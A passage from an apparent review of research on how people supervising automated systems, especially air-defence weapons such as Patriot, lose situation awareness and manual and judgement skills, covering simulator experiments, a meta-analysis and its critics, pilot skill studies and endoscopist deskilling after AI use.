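The experiment can't fully separate passive processing from misplaced trust, though. It varied how much of the decision belonged to the participant, and a person with nothing to decide also has less reason to question the system. Someone who trusts an expert system might read the numbers well enough to repeat them but not bother to compare them with each other. That would reduce comprehension and leave perception intact, as in the experiment. A better test would tell participants that the system was unreliable and still allow them only to watch. If comprehension fell anyway, trust could not be the main reason. The experiment also cannot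 show the effect of boredom after many uneventful hours, because a laboratory session is much shorter than an air-defence watch.

Memory may be part of the explanation. People generally remember an answer better if they produced it themselves than if they read it, so an operator who worked out that an aircraft was friendly should be more likely to remember why. Applying this finding to supervision is plausible, but the 1995 experiment did not test it. Automating decisions also does not always reduce awareness. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found higher awareness when the computer took over decision-making.

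Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern in a ship simulator experiment, reported in *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?* Sixteen students each took a small cargo ship along two routes through a Danish fjord, steering one with a joystick and letting an autopilot steer the other. The researchers stopped the simulator three times on each route and asked two questions about each level of awareness.

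The students had less situation awareness on autopilot, mainly at the third level, projection. Their overall scores for perception and comprehension did not fall significantly. They were worse at reporting how many vessels were nearby, but somewhat better at describing the buildings on the shore, a control question that the researchers did not test for significance. The students had apparently stayed alert but were looking at the scenery.

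The projection questions asked for the distance to the next waypoint and the change of course to make there. People need both facts when steering by hand but not when on autopilot, and the distance was on a tablet in front of them. The result may therefore show that people stop tracking information they no longer use, rather than that they get worse at prediction in general. That would still be a serious problem in a takeover, since the person taking the helm needs those facts immediately. Similarly, an air defence operator might stop tracking how many seconds remain before an aircraft crosses the firing line, because the computer is counting them.

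### Feedback that no longer arrives

Automation can also hide information from the operator. In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines 747 lost power over the Pacific. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the crew had noticed the engine failure and were trying to restart the engine, but did not notice that they were gradually losing control of the aircraft because the autopilot was masking it. The aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Kaber and Endsley misdate the incident to 1989 and, contrary to the board's findings, write that the pilot did not know about the failing engine because the autopilot compensated for it.

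A pilot flying by hand would have had to hold the controls further and further to one side to keep the aircraft straight, and might have felt the problem developing. The autopilot made those corrections instead, so the pilot did not feel them. Bainbridge described the same danger in process plants.

Operators first lose perception, and they cannot restore it through effort if the display does not show the information they need. *Autonomous Horizons* lists interfaces that give little feedback on the system's state as a separate cause of lost awareness. The operator's interpretation may then be reasonable given the available evidence.

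When a computer classifies aircraft, air-defence operators can lose their sense of how doubtful a decision was. This is only loosely comparable to flying, where pilots can feel the aircraft through the control stick. Someone who classifies an aircraft by hand sees which facts fit and which do not. A computer may weigh the same conflicting facts but display only one word. If it labels both an obvious missile and a borderline case "hostile", the operator gets no hint that the second deserves more attention. The Gettysburg crew lost another kind of feedback when their IFF equipment failed without their knowledge.

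These causes probably reinforce each other. A display that never shows uncertainty encourages trust, and an operator who trusts the system has less reason to watch it or think about what it is doing. Endsley (2023) argues that as automation gets better and more reliable, its operators become less likely to be aware of critical information and able to take over.

### Freezing the simulation

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is the usual objective test of situation awareness. The researcher stops a simulation without warning, blanks the display and asks the operator what is happening. The researcher then checks the answers against the simulation's record of the true situation.

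In the ship experiment, for example, students had to say how many vessels were nearby, draw the ship's position on a map and state the depth of water under the keel. Müller-Plath and colleagues gave each answer zero, one or two points, depending on how much any error would matter for safe navigation. They then added up the scores from the three stops.

Researchers have recently used the same technique with people who supervise or work alongside robots. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), 66 people oversaw unmanned ground vehicles in a simulation that paused five times per session. At each pause they answered a question about perception, one about comprehension and one about projection for each vehicle. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) used the technique outside a simulator, with participants who wore augmented-reality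 headsets while working near a moving robot. At three points the researchers stopped the robot, whited out the headset and asked six questions about the robot and nearby hazards. These experiments compared kinds of training and kinds of display, so they don't measure how much awareness a person loses by supervising instead of doing the work.

The method needs several stops to produce reliable scores, and after the first one participants know what to watch for. Müller-Plath and colleagues think this made their students unrealistically well informed, and that awareness at sea may be worse. They would fix this by testing each person only once, which takes many more people.

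Testing situation awareness with a blank screen also tests memory. An operator who can't recall an aircraft's altitude but would find it in half a second scores the same as one who doesn't know where to look. The score may underrate the first operator if the takeover lasts several minutes. With ten seconds left, a single half-second lookup still matters little, but an operator who has to look up six facts and work out how they fit together could run out of time.

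The researcher also has to choose the questions in advance. A test for Patriot crews could easily have covered the position and speed of every track and still missed the error that killed Lieutenant White. To catch it, someone would have had to think to ask what would happen if a launcher went from standby to ready.

Finally, stopping the simulation to ask questions interrupts the performance the researcher wants to explain. Kaber and Endsley dealt with this in their laboratory experiment by separating the questions and the takeovers into different trials. Thirty students eliminated coloured boxes moving across a screen, with varying amounts of help from a computer. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the computer handed control back to the student three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the simulation froze for questions. This kept the two measurements from interfering with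 each other, but it left no record of what a student was aware of at the moment of a takeover.

### Asking people how aware they are

Asking people to rate their own awareness is much easier, and can be done after a real mission as well as a simulated one. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) used both methods with people working with groups of robots. It describes the most popular questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which has ten questions about three things: the demands on the person's attention, their supply of attention, and their understanding of the situation. The score is understanding − (demand − supply).

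This formula is awkward for studying passive monitoring because the score rises when demand falls, even if the operator reports no better understanding. Suppose an operator rates understanding at 15 and supply at 20 in both a busy hour and a quiet one. If the demand rating drops from 18 in the busy hour to 6 in the quiet one, the score rises from 17 to 29. Boredom might lower the supply rating and cancel some of that increase, but a quiet watch can still get a high score.

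People are also poor judges of their own awareness. Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very weak correlation between self-ratings and objective measures, partly because people don't know what information they are missing. In a survey of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46 per cent believed that the Autopilot driver-assistance system improved their situation awareness, while 45 per cent reported increased complacency. Endsley suggests that drivers with an autopilot are free to look around and may sometimes know more than usual, but at other times they know less and cannot tell the difference.

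Some recent experiments measure how aware operators feel, which may differ from how aware they are. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), for example, had 18 people monitor ground and aerial vehicles for hazards, with visual warnings, tactile warnings or both. It measured awareness with SART, a questionnaire in which people rate their own awareness.

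In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without producing an error message. Participants were often highly confident while missing these silent defects. They ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, or saw evidence of it and misread it. The experiment measured how well people oversaw the agent and did not test the three levels of awareness. Still, a silent defect is a fairly good analogue of a wrong target label, which also looks the same as a right one.

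Operators who have lost track of the situation may not feel lost, so they may not ask for help or look more closely when they most need to. Their assurance that they are following the situation is therefore weak evidence that they could take over.

### Does the concept explain anything?

Some critics object that "lost situation awareness" is merely another name for a bad decision. They argue that an investigator reasons in a circle by inferring lost awareness from an operator's wrong response and then using it to explain that response. The explanation therefore adds nothing to the description of the accident.

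Many accident reports can fairly be criticized for inferring poor situation awareness after the fact. Navy investigators wrote that the captain of the Gettysburg "had low situational awareness", but they inferred this afterwards from what he and the crew had done and said. Their specific findings were more useful, such as the crew's false belief that the IFF equipment was working, and the report would lose little without the phrase. Statistics that attribute a large share of accidents to poor awareness have the same weakness, because analysts apply the label after they know the outcome.

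The criticism is weaker against experiments that measure awareness separately from performance. A student who gives the wrong distance to a waypoint has made a definite error, whether or not a collision follows. Endsley and Kiris found that low awareness and slow decisions occurred together, which did not follow from the definitions alone.

Automation could reduce people's situation awareness and separately slow their recovery from a failure, for instance because they were surprised or had to get used to making decisions again. Finding both effects together therefore does not prove that one caused the other. A stronger experiment would keep the automation the same, brief some participants accurately just before the failure, and test whether they recovered faster.

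Endsley also calls the link between awareness and the outcome "probabilistic" in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, and she has never claimed that one determines the other. A person can succeed by luck despite a poor grasp of the situation, or understand it completely and have no way to act. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) similarly treats awareness as one requirement of effective supervision, alongside an accurate idea of how the system behaves, the authority to intervene and enough time to do so.

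This answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can explain away a badly informed operator who succeeds or a well-informed one who fails. Much of the supporting work also comes from Endsley, who defined the three levels, devised the main test, co-wrote the 1995 experiment and conducted the meta-analysis of self-ratings. The ship experiment is valuable partly because an unconnected group ran it, although it tested only 16 students.

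The concept of situation awareness is most useful when it leads to a question with a checkable answer. For example, a trainer could have checked on any day before 2 April 2003 whether the tactical director knew that the batteries were in automatic mode. Asking only whether the director had situation awareness leads to arguments about hindsight.

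## Why more automation makes recovery harder

Automation varies in how much of a job it does. A radar that only displays an aircraft leaves the operator to decide what it is and how to respond, while a system that labels the aircraft and fires at it leaves the operator little to do. If passive monitoring weakens situation awareness, operators should find it harder to take over from machines that do more. Laboratory experiments, mostly with students, give this prediction some support. Researchers disagree about whether it holds for trained crews.

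### From detecting to firing

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with machines, divided tasks into four stages at which a machine can help. The stages fit an air-defence engagement fairly well:

- Gathering information corresponds to detecting. The radar finds an object and follows it, and the computer may filter out tracks that look unimportant.
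- Analysing information corresponds to classifying. The computer combines the object's speed, height and reply to the radio query into a label such as "hostile".
- Choosing an action corresponds to selecting a target. Someone or something has to decide whether to attack the object, when, and from which launcher.
- Carrying out the action corresponds to firing and guiding the missile.

A machine can do more or less of the work within each stage. When choosing a target, for example, it might list every possible target, recommend one, or pick one and attack unless the operator objects. The degree of automation rises when a machine takes on more stages or does more within a stage. Patriot's automatic mode therefore has a higher degree of automation than its semi-automatic mode.

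Weapons can be ranked by their degree of automation, but nobody can say that one is twice as automated as another. Some pairs cannot even be ranked, such as a system that classifies everything but leaves the firing to a person, and one that classifies nothing but fires automatically at whatever the operator points to.

### Eighteen experiments

Wickens (2021) compares automation to a tree in a NASA talk, *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*. The comparison illustrates what researchers call the lumberjack effect, the prediction that a higher degree of automation will improve results while the automation works and make them worse when it fails.

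In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, and again by how well people performed. They measured how closely the two rankings agreed using a statistic called Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if the rankings put every pair of conditions in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders, and 0 if they show no overall relationship.

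In an experiment that compares three degrees of automation, tau is −1 if people recover worse at each step up, and about −.82 if they recover equally well at the lower two degrees and worse at the highest.

The meta-analysis averaged the tau values from the separate experiments:

| Outcome | Average tau | Experiments | Rose with automation | Little or no relationship | Fell with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
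| Routine performance | .509 | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Return-to-manual performance | −.337 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Situation awareness | −.294 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −.242 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The evidence that more automation improves performance is much stronger than the evidence that it makes recovery harder. Twelve of 16 experiments found that people and machines together did better with more automation, as long as the automation worked. Only nine experiments tested return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do the task by hand after the automation stops. Just over half of those found that it fell with more automation.

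The figure for situation awareness is weaker still. It barely reached statistical significance on a one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction, and would not have reached it on an ordinary two-sided test. Some of the experiments also didn't measure awareness directly, so for those Onnasch and colleagues counted errors such as following wrong advice as signs that people had lost it. This is close to the circular reasoning that critics of situation awareness object to.

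The many zeros are hard to interpret because Onnasch and colleagues treated two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. A zero could mean that automation made no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Tau also does not measure the size of an effect, so a value of −.337 does not mean that people performed a third worse, and nobody can use it to calculate how many extra seconds an operator would need.

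The return-to-manual figure is also hard to apply to weapons because it comes from experiments in which the automation broke down completely and people had to do its work. An air-defence crew would face something similar if its computer stopped classifying aircraft during an attack. But the Patriot crews in 2003 had a computer that was still running and had given them a wrong answer. They needed to notice the error and stop the missile rather than do the whole job by hand.

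### When the machine starts to choose

Onnasch and colleagues thought the harm was greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Six of the 18 experiments compared conditions on either side of this threshold. In these, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, a much steeper fall than in the full set.

One explanation is that people who choose actions themselves have to keep up with the situation to do so. This fits the idea of passive processing. A weapons designer could apply it by letting the computer detect and classify possible targets but leaving a person to choose among them.

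However, the −.90 rests on only two of the six experiments, because the other four did not measure return-to-manual performance. The two values were −.82 and −1. Both experiments came from the same Berlin research group, and members of that group helped write the meta-analysis. One was the space-capsule experiment by Manzey and colleagues. The threshold is a reasonable hypothesis, but two experiments from one group are not enough to establish it.

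Other results only partly fit the idea that more automation makes recovery harder. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people did a simulated control task, dividing the work with a computer in various ways. In normal operation, their performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions. When the automation failed, people recovered worse if the computer had been carrying out the actions. Automating the actions therefore harmed recovery, while automating the choice of action was associated with higher situation awareness.

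If the threshold is real, it falls in a different place from the one military categories suggest. An operator who approves each shot is in the loop, but if the computer picked the target, it has already made part of the choice. This suggests that such an operator may be nearly as badly placed to take over as one who can only veto. An operator who selects targets from a list of classified aircraft would be on the safer side of the threshold, although a wrong classification could still mislead them.

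### Submarines and a simulated cockpit

The military experiments closest to air defence use a simulated submarine. Participants watch a display of nearby vessels, called contacts, and work out what each one is and how close it will come. Air-defence operators also have to track and identify many moving objects on a display. But the participants are not submariners, the contacts move slowly, and nobody fires a weapon.

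Chen and colleagues published three such experiments in 2017. Their automation gathered and analysed information but made no decisions. When it ran continuously, participants performed better and reported less workload than they did without it, but they had less situation awareness. They also did worse on an unautomated task that needed some of the same information. However, they did not perform significantly worse when they went back to working by hand.

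This is roughly what the threshold hypothesis predicts for return-to-manual performance, since the automation did not make the choice. The loss of awareness is less reassuring, because a system that only detects and classifies may still leave its operator knowing less about the contacts.

*Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (Tatasciore et al., 2022) compared participants who had no automation, participants whose computer recommended actions, and participants whose computer carried them out. The task was to classify contacts, mark each one's closest point of approach and dive when necessary. Late in the task, the automation began to misclassify contacts.

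The participants whose computer acted for them were less likely to notice the failure than those whose computer only made recommendations. Just after the failure, they also classified less accurately than people who had worked without automation throughout. But they showed no loss of situation awareness, and when they had to work by hand again, they did as well as the people who had never used automation.

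I think most readers would find this pattern more worrying for weapons. The participants could still do the task but were slower to realize that they needed to. An air-defence operator could likewise pass every test of skill and knowledge and still let the missile go. The experiment also suggests that measuring only return-to-manual performance could make a highly automated weapon look safer than it is, because the researcher, rather than the operator, decides when the takeover begins.

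Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, studied the decision to fire. Twelve pilots in a flight simulator had to follow a flight path, correct abnormal lights and gauges, and attack ground targets. The targets were cubes, spheres and pyramids, and each shape required a different weapon. In one six-minute trial, the computer found and identified the targets, chose the weapons and fired them. In another, the computer still found and identified the targets and chose the weapons, but the pilot fired them. The pilots also flew three four-minute trials in which they did everything by hand.

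The pilots followed the flight path most accurately when the computer did all the targeting. But they responded faster to the lights and gauges when they kept control of firing, taking 3.28 seconds on average instead of 3.81. Hancock regards this as support for leaving the release of weapons to the pilot. The support is weak because the difference was half a second on a separate task, and the pilots flew more accurately with full automation. They reported no difference in workload.

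Hancock also had the computer choose the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial. When the computer also fired the weapons, the pilots failed to report the error only once. That is much better than research on vigilance would suggest, but the conditions were favorable. The pilots knew they would have to say how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly, and they had to stay alert for only six minutes, with about one target a minute. They also reported the error after the trial, so the experiment does not show whether they would have caught it in time to stop the shot.

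### A realistic control room

Most of this evidence comes from people who learned the task on the day. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear power plants, think we can learn little from it about trained operators. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. Those four supplied 12 tau values, ten of which were zero. Of the other two, one came from commercial pilots, who did better with more automation, and the other came from military personnel, who did worse with it even though it was working.

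Only one of the meta-analysis's four experiments on people with relevant expertise measured return-to-manual performance. That experiment, with air traffic controllers, found no relationship between return-to-manual performance and the degree of automation. Having only one such result is a serious gap, and the results of zero among the four experiments are weak evidence that automation has no effect. The experiment with military personnel had six participants, and another had three in each condition, so both could easily have missed a real effect.

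Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that degrees of automation describe real equipment. Several airlines tried to define levels of cockpit automation for their pilots but dropped the idea because pilots can switch an aircraft's automatic functions on and off in many combinations. Patriot is similarly hard to place on a single scale when it is in automatic mode with its launchers on standby.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear plant's entire control room. Eight licensed crews each worked through procedures at four degrees of automation, with a computer system doing anywhere from none to nearly all of the work. During a routine test of the pressure-relief system, one valve stuck open, and the crew could deal with it by closing another valve. The fault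 mattered again during a later disturbance and once more when the reactor shut down automatically.

Under the lumberjack effect, the crews with the most automation should have coped worst with the stuck valve. Jamieson and Skraaning found no such difference, and no effect on workload. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack effect implies that it should fall.

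Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Endsley agreed with four of the objections in 2024. Jamieson and Skraaning defended their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), and again in response to Endsley.

In the objection most important for weapons, Wickens and colleagues argue that the lumberjack effect is about failures of the automation, but in this experiment the automation worked and the valve broke. A computer that helps a crew through a procedure might reasonably help more with a broken valve when it does more of the work. Endsley disagrees, because automation often has trouble when something outside it breaks.

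Both kinds of failure occur in air defence. The Gettysburg's IFF equipment was faulty, whereas the computer mislabelled the Tornado by following its own rules for recognizing missiles. The nuclear experiment is closer to the Gettysburg case, but it is only a loose match for either. The experiment's automated procedure could not continue past the stuck valve, so the crew had a sign that something was wrong, but a wrong label does not interrupt anything.

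The measure of situation awareness is the weakest part of the experiment. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with experts' ratings. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The crew of the Vincennes could have done well on such a questionnaire, because they presumably knew that the airliner's altitude was important, even though they thought it was descending when it was climbing. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that pausing a realistic simulation to ask questions disrupts the work, and that no test of awareness is well established for control rooms. That explains why they used the questionnaire, but does not make it a good test of whether operators know what is happening now.

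The critics also think eight crews were too few to reveal a difference in performance. Jamieson and Skraaning answer this criticism better, because they added results from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and still found no significant effect on response time or task performance. They could have missed a small effect, but probably not a large one.

Wickens and colleagues give some weight to the operators' own reports that they had more trouble with being out of the loop as the degree of automation rose. Jamieson and Skraaning think the operators may simply have been unfamiliar with the new system or disliked it. Since people are poor judges of their own awareness, the ratings are not strong evidence for either side. The remaining objection is that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether automation helps when it works. This is true,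 but few people doubt that working automation helps.

Endsley adds that the fault probably did not surprise the crews after the first scenario, since a valve stuck open in all four, and that the crews had no competing tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning reject both points. They say that crews dealt with several problems at once, that many did not learn the remedy from one scenario to the next, and that some never found it.

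She also argues that the effect has already occurred outside the laboratory. She takes a published list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation and attributes 58 per cent of them to poor awareness or being out of the loop. The list shows that experienced pilots can get into this state. But it contains only cases that involved automation and went wrong, so it cannot show that the risk increases with the degree of automation. That would require knowing how often pilots recovered, and how often they failed to recover with simpler equipment.

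Research at the Idaho National Laboratory helps explain the disagreement. *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) compared manual control, full automation and two arrangements in between. The researchers were also interested in nuclear plants, but they used a simplified simulation of a chemical plant, based on one they had designed for psychology students to run with little training. More automation improved results in normal running but worsened both awareness and results after a fault, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

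The two experiments differ in their operators, tasks, faults and measures of awareness, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. The comparison is consistent with Jamieson and Skraaning's view that the effect occurs mainly in simple tasks and among novices, but also with the view that their experiment was a poor test. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex work.

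Endsley's broader defence is that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic. More automation makes trouble more likely, but good displays, training or a lack of distractions can prevent it. Jamieson and Skraaning object that the theory makes a general prediction, so its supporters cannot explain away a contrary experiment by suggesting special conditions afterwards. They are right about that, but their own result is too weak to show that trained crews are immune. It seems more likely that the effect is real but depends on conditions that nobody has identified.

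### Novices, experts and air-defence crews

How these findings apply to weapons depends on whether weapon operators are more like the students or the licensed reactor crews. Military operators are not novices, but Hawley found that Patriot crews often moved on before they became proficient, so a result from licensed nuclear operators may be too optimistic for them.

Both sides' experiments may also underestimate the problem because the automation in them failed too often. People who have just seen automation fail tend to catch the next failure more easily, and many experiments include several failures in one session. Jamieson and Skraaning's crews faced a stuck valve in every scenario, whereas a weapon's operator may see months of correct classifications before the first wrong one.

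The evidence gives designers reason to doubt that an operator can take over equally well from any degree of automation. It does not show how much slower or less reliable the operator of a fully automatic weapon would be than one who approves each shot. The Army could measure the difference in its training simulators by having some of its crews approve each shot and others supervise the automatic mode. Each crew would stand a long, quiet watch with a single mislabelled friendly aircraft near the end.

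## How manual and judgement skills fade

In most experiments on return-to-manual performance, people learn a task and take it over from the machine on the same day. An air-defence operator may have to take over after months of monitoring the system, and by then may understand the situation well but no longer have the skills to respond to it.

People can lack a skill for three reasons: they lost it through disuse, they started work after the automation arrived and never learned it, or nobody could ever do the task by hand.

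Air defence operators can lack a manual skill because they have lost it, because they never learned it, or because no human can do the task. An officer who moved to Patriot from Hawk, its less automated predecessor, might slowly lose the skill of judging aircraft without the computer's label. A recruit who has only ever watched Patriot in automatic mode may never have learned it. Neither could work out how to intercept a ballistic missile by hand. Practice can restore a lost skill and teaching can supply a missing one, but neither helps with a task beyond human ability.

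Most measurements concern lost skills, and most come from airline pilots. Applying these results to operators of autonomous weapons is an inference, and probably an optimistic one, because pilots learn to fly by hand before they rely on an autopilot and airlines regularly test them in simulators.

### Flying by hand

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline in a simulator. They had to approach a runway on one engine in a crosswind, without the autopilot, the automatic throttle or the display that normally shows them how to steer. Cloud hid the runway, so they had to break off the landing and climb away. An examiner judged that 78 per cent flew to the standard the airline wanted and that the other 22 per cent were tolerable but noticeably weaker.

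The number of approaches a pilot had flown by hand in the previous month predicted performance, but total flying hours did not. Pilots with more practice in that month kept a steadier airspeed (the correlation between practice and variation in speed was −.44) and generally made gentler control movements. Years spent on older, less automated aircraft had a weaker effect, changing how pilots moved the controls but not how accurately the aircraft followed its path.

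Pilots have some choice about how often they fly by hand, so the good ones may do it more. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots avoid hand-flying because they don't want to set off alerts in the software that monitors their flights, and a pilot who expects to fly badly has more reason to worry about those alerts. On the other hand, all 66 pilots had just passed their annual licence check, so Ebbatson may have seen a narrower range of ability than there is among airline pilots.

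For *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014), Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues had an airline schedule nearly all the pilots as part of their duties, rather than relying on volunteers. They compared 27 long-haul captains, who had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had averaged 16.6. In the simulator, the autopilot failed before landing, and the pilots had to follow the runway's guidance beam by hand. Seven captains but only two first officers strayed outside the limits pilots must stay within to keep their licences.

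The captains had more than four times as many flying hours as the first officers, so experience had not protected them. But they were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. Their recent simulator sessions had focused on decision-making rather than hand-flying. Any of these differences might have contributed to the result.

*Flying the Needles* (2016) addresses some of these doubts. It reports a test of 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and long-haul pilots flew worse. Recent practice also predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school. If age or rank had caused the earlier result, the main gap should have been between captains and first officers. Aircraft type could still explain part of the difference between fleets, but the case that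 precise control depends on recent practice is now fairly strong.

### Navigation and diagnosis

A pilot flying by hand also has to know where the aircraft is, what to do next and whether the instruments are right. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested these mental skills as well as steering. The 16 Boeing 747 pilots in the study averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

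The pilots rarely went off course, but they had more trouble holding the right speed, especially when breaking off a landing. Casner and colleagues considered them rusty rather than incapable.

Navigation was worse. The researchers took away the computer that tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along the route, and had the pilots use older radio beacons. All but one could still tune a beacon, and all but one could fly to it, so they still knew how to use the equipment. But seven of the 16 misjudged when to break off the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

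The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and disabled the warnings that normally identify them. With one exception, every pilot remarked each time that something was wrong, but dealing with the fault was harder. When an altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it away from their assigned altitude, including all five who did not check the other altimeters. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the warning that the wings were about to lose lift, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest.

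The Patriot crews of 2003 had a similar difficulty, since they noticed the symbol on the screen but misunderstood it.

Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they began using automation, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. The navigation and diagnosis tasks may also have been harder than the steering. The pilots had practised some skills more than others. Of the 16 pilots, 11 at least sometimes flew by hand with a display showing them how to steer, but none practised navigating by beacons alone.

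An earlier experiment, which Casner and colleagues used as their starting point, helps with the last problem. In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still steer surprisingly well, but their mental skills, such as remembering procedures, had deteriorated significantly. Mental skills do seem to fade faster, since both kinds of skill had gone without practice for the same time and uneven practice therefore cannot explain the difference.

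This result is compatible with the long-haul captains' poor steering because the two studies used different standards. Casner and colleagues counted an error on the approach only if the guidance needle reached the end of its scale, whereas Haslbeck and colleagues used the stricter licensing limit. Without practice, pilots may lose precision long before they lose the ability to steer.

### Which mental skills fade

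The best evidence of skill loss in pilots concerns manual control, which matters mainly for weapons a person can aim or steer by hand. Most of a weapon operator's task is judgement. The evidence on diagnosis comes from fewer people, but diagnosis is closer to what an air-defence operator has to do. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work", and that the more worrying problems appeared in this work.

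*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, examined which cognitive skills fade most when pilots stop flying. It compared eight pilots who were flying regularly, eight who had stopped 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight who had stopped 12 to 24 months earlier on a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Collecting information, combining it and making estimates appeared to suffer more than predicting, planning and communicating.

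Pilots also seemed to forget how the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer worked together more readily than they forgot the basic principles of flight controls and engines. Half of the pilots, including some who were flying regularly, had trouble programming and checking a holding pattern. Air defence operators might similarly forget what happens when a launcher goes from standby to ready in automatic mode. This comparison is speculative because the experiment tested time away from flying rather than time spent watching automation, and the groups were very small.

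Watching a machine may preserve some skills if the person follows what it is doing. About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked their pilots what they were thinking about. When the autopilot was flying, 20 per cent of the pilots' thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 7 per cent when they flew without the autopilot or steering display. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation of .56).

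Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had lost skill because they had fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigated. But a pilot who daydreams during a test may do badly without having lost any skill. If the researchers are right, an operator could stay in practice by working out each classification before looking at the computer's answer, though few people could keep that up through a long, quiet watch.

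People may also misjudge how much skill they have lost. In Ebbatson's sample, 77 per cent thought flying a highly automated aircraft had worn down their manual skills, so many were aware of the general problem. But Gillen (2010) found in *Diminishing Skills?* that 30 airline pilots flew basic manoeuvres below the standard for a US airline licence, and Haslbeck and colleagues report that pilots in Gillen's research had rated themselves more highly than their flying deserved.

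### Endoscopists who worked with AI

Looking for growths on a video screen is closer to an air-defence operator's work than landing an airliner is. Endoscopists do this when they examine the bowel through a camera, partly to find adenomas, which can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The system was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could see how the doctors performed without it.

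In the three months before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they performed without AI. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each.

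This was an observational study with no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes during the study could have affected the result. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The doctors may have been hurrying, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, so they could not check whether they were hurrying.

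The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, more than without AI in the same months but less than the 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced. If AI helps detection and the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the rate with AI should have been above 28.4 per cent. Haste or a different mix of patients could have lowered the rates both with and without AI. The doctors might also have become less observant even when using AI. The difference between 25.3 and 28.4 per cent was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

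It is also surprising that doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience would lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors would be unlikely to change much in so short a time, but they use this to dismiss other explanations and don't apply it to their own. Perhaps the doctors could see as well as ever but looked less hard because they had got used to a machine pointing things out. The researchers suggest something like this when they say that doctors may become less motivated and focused without AI.

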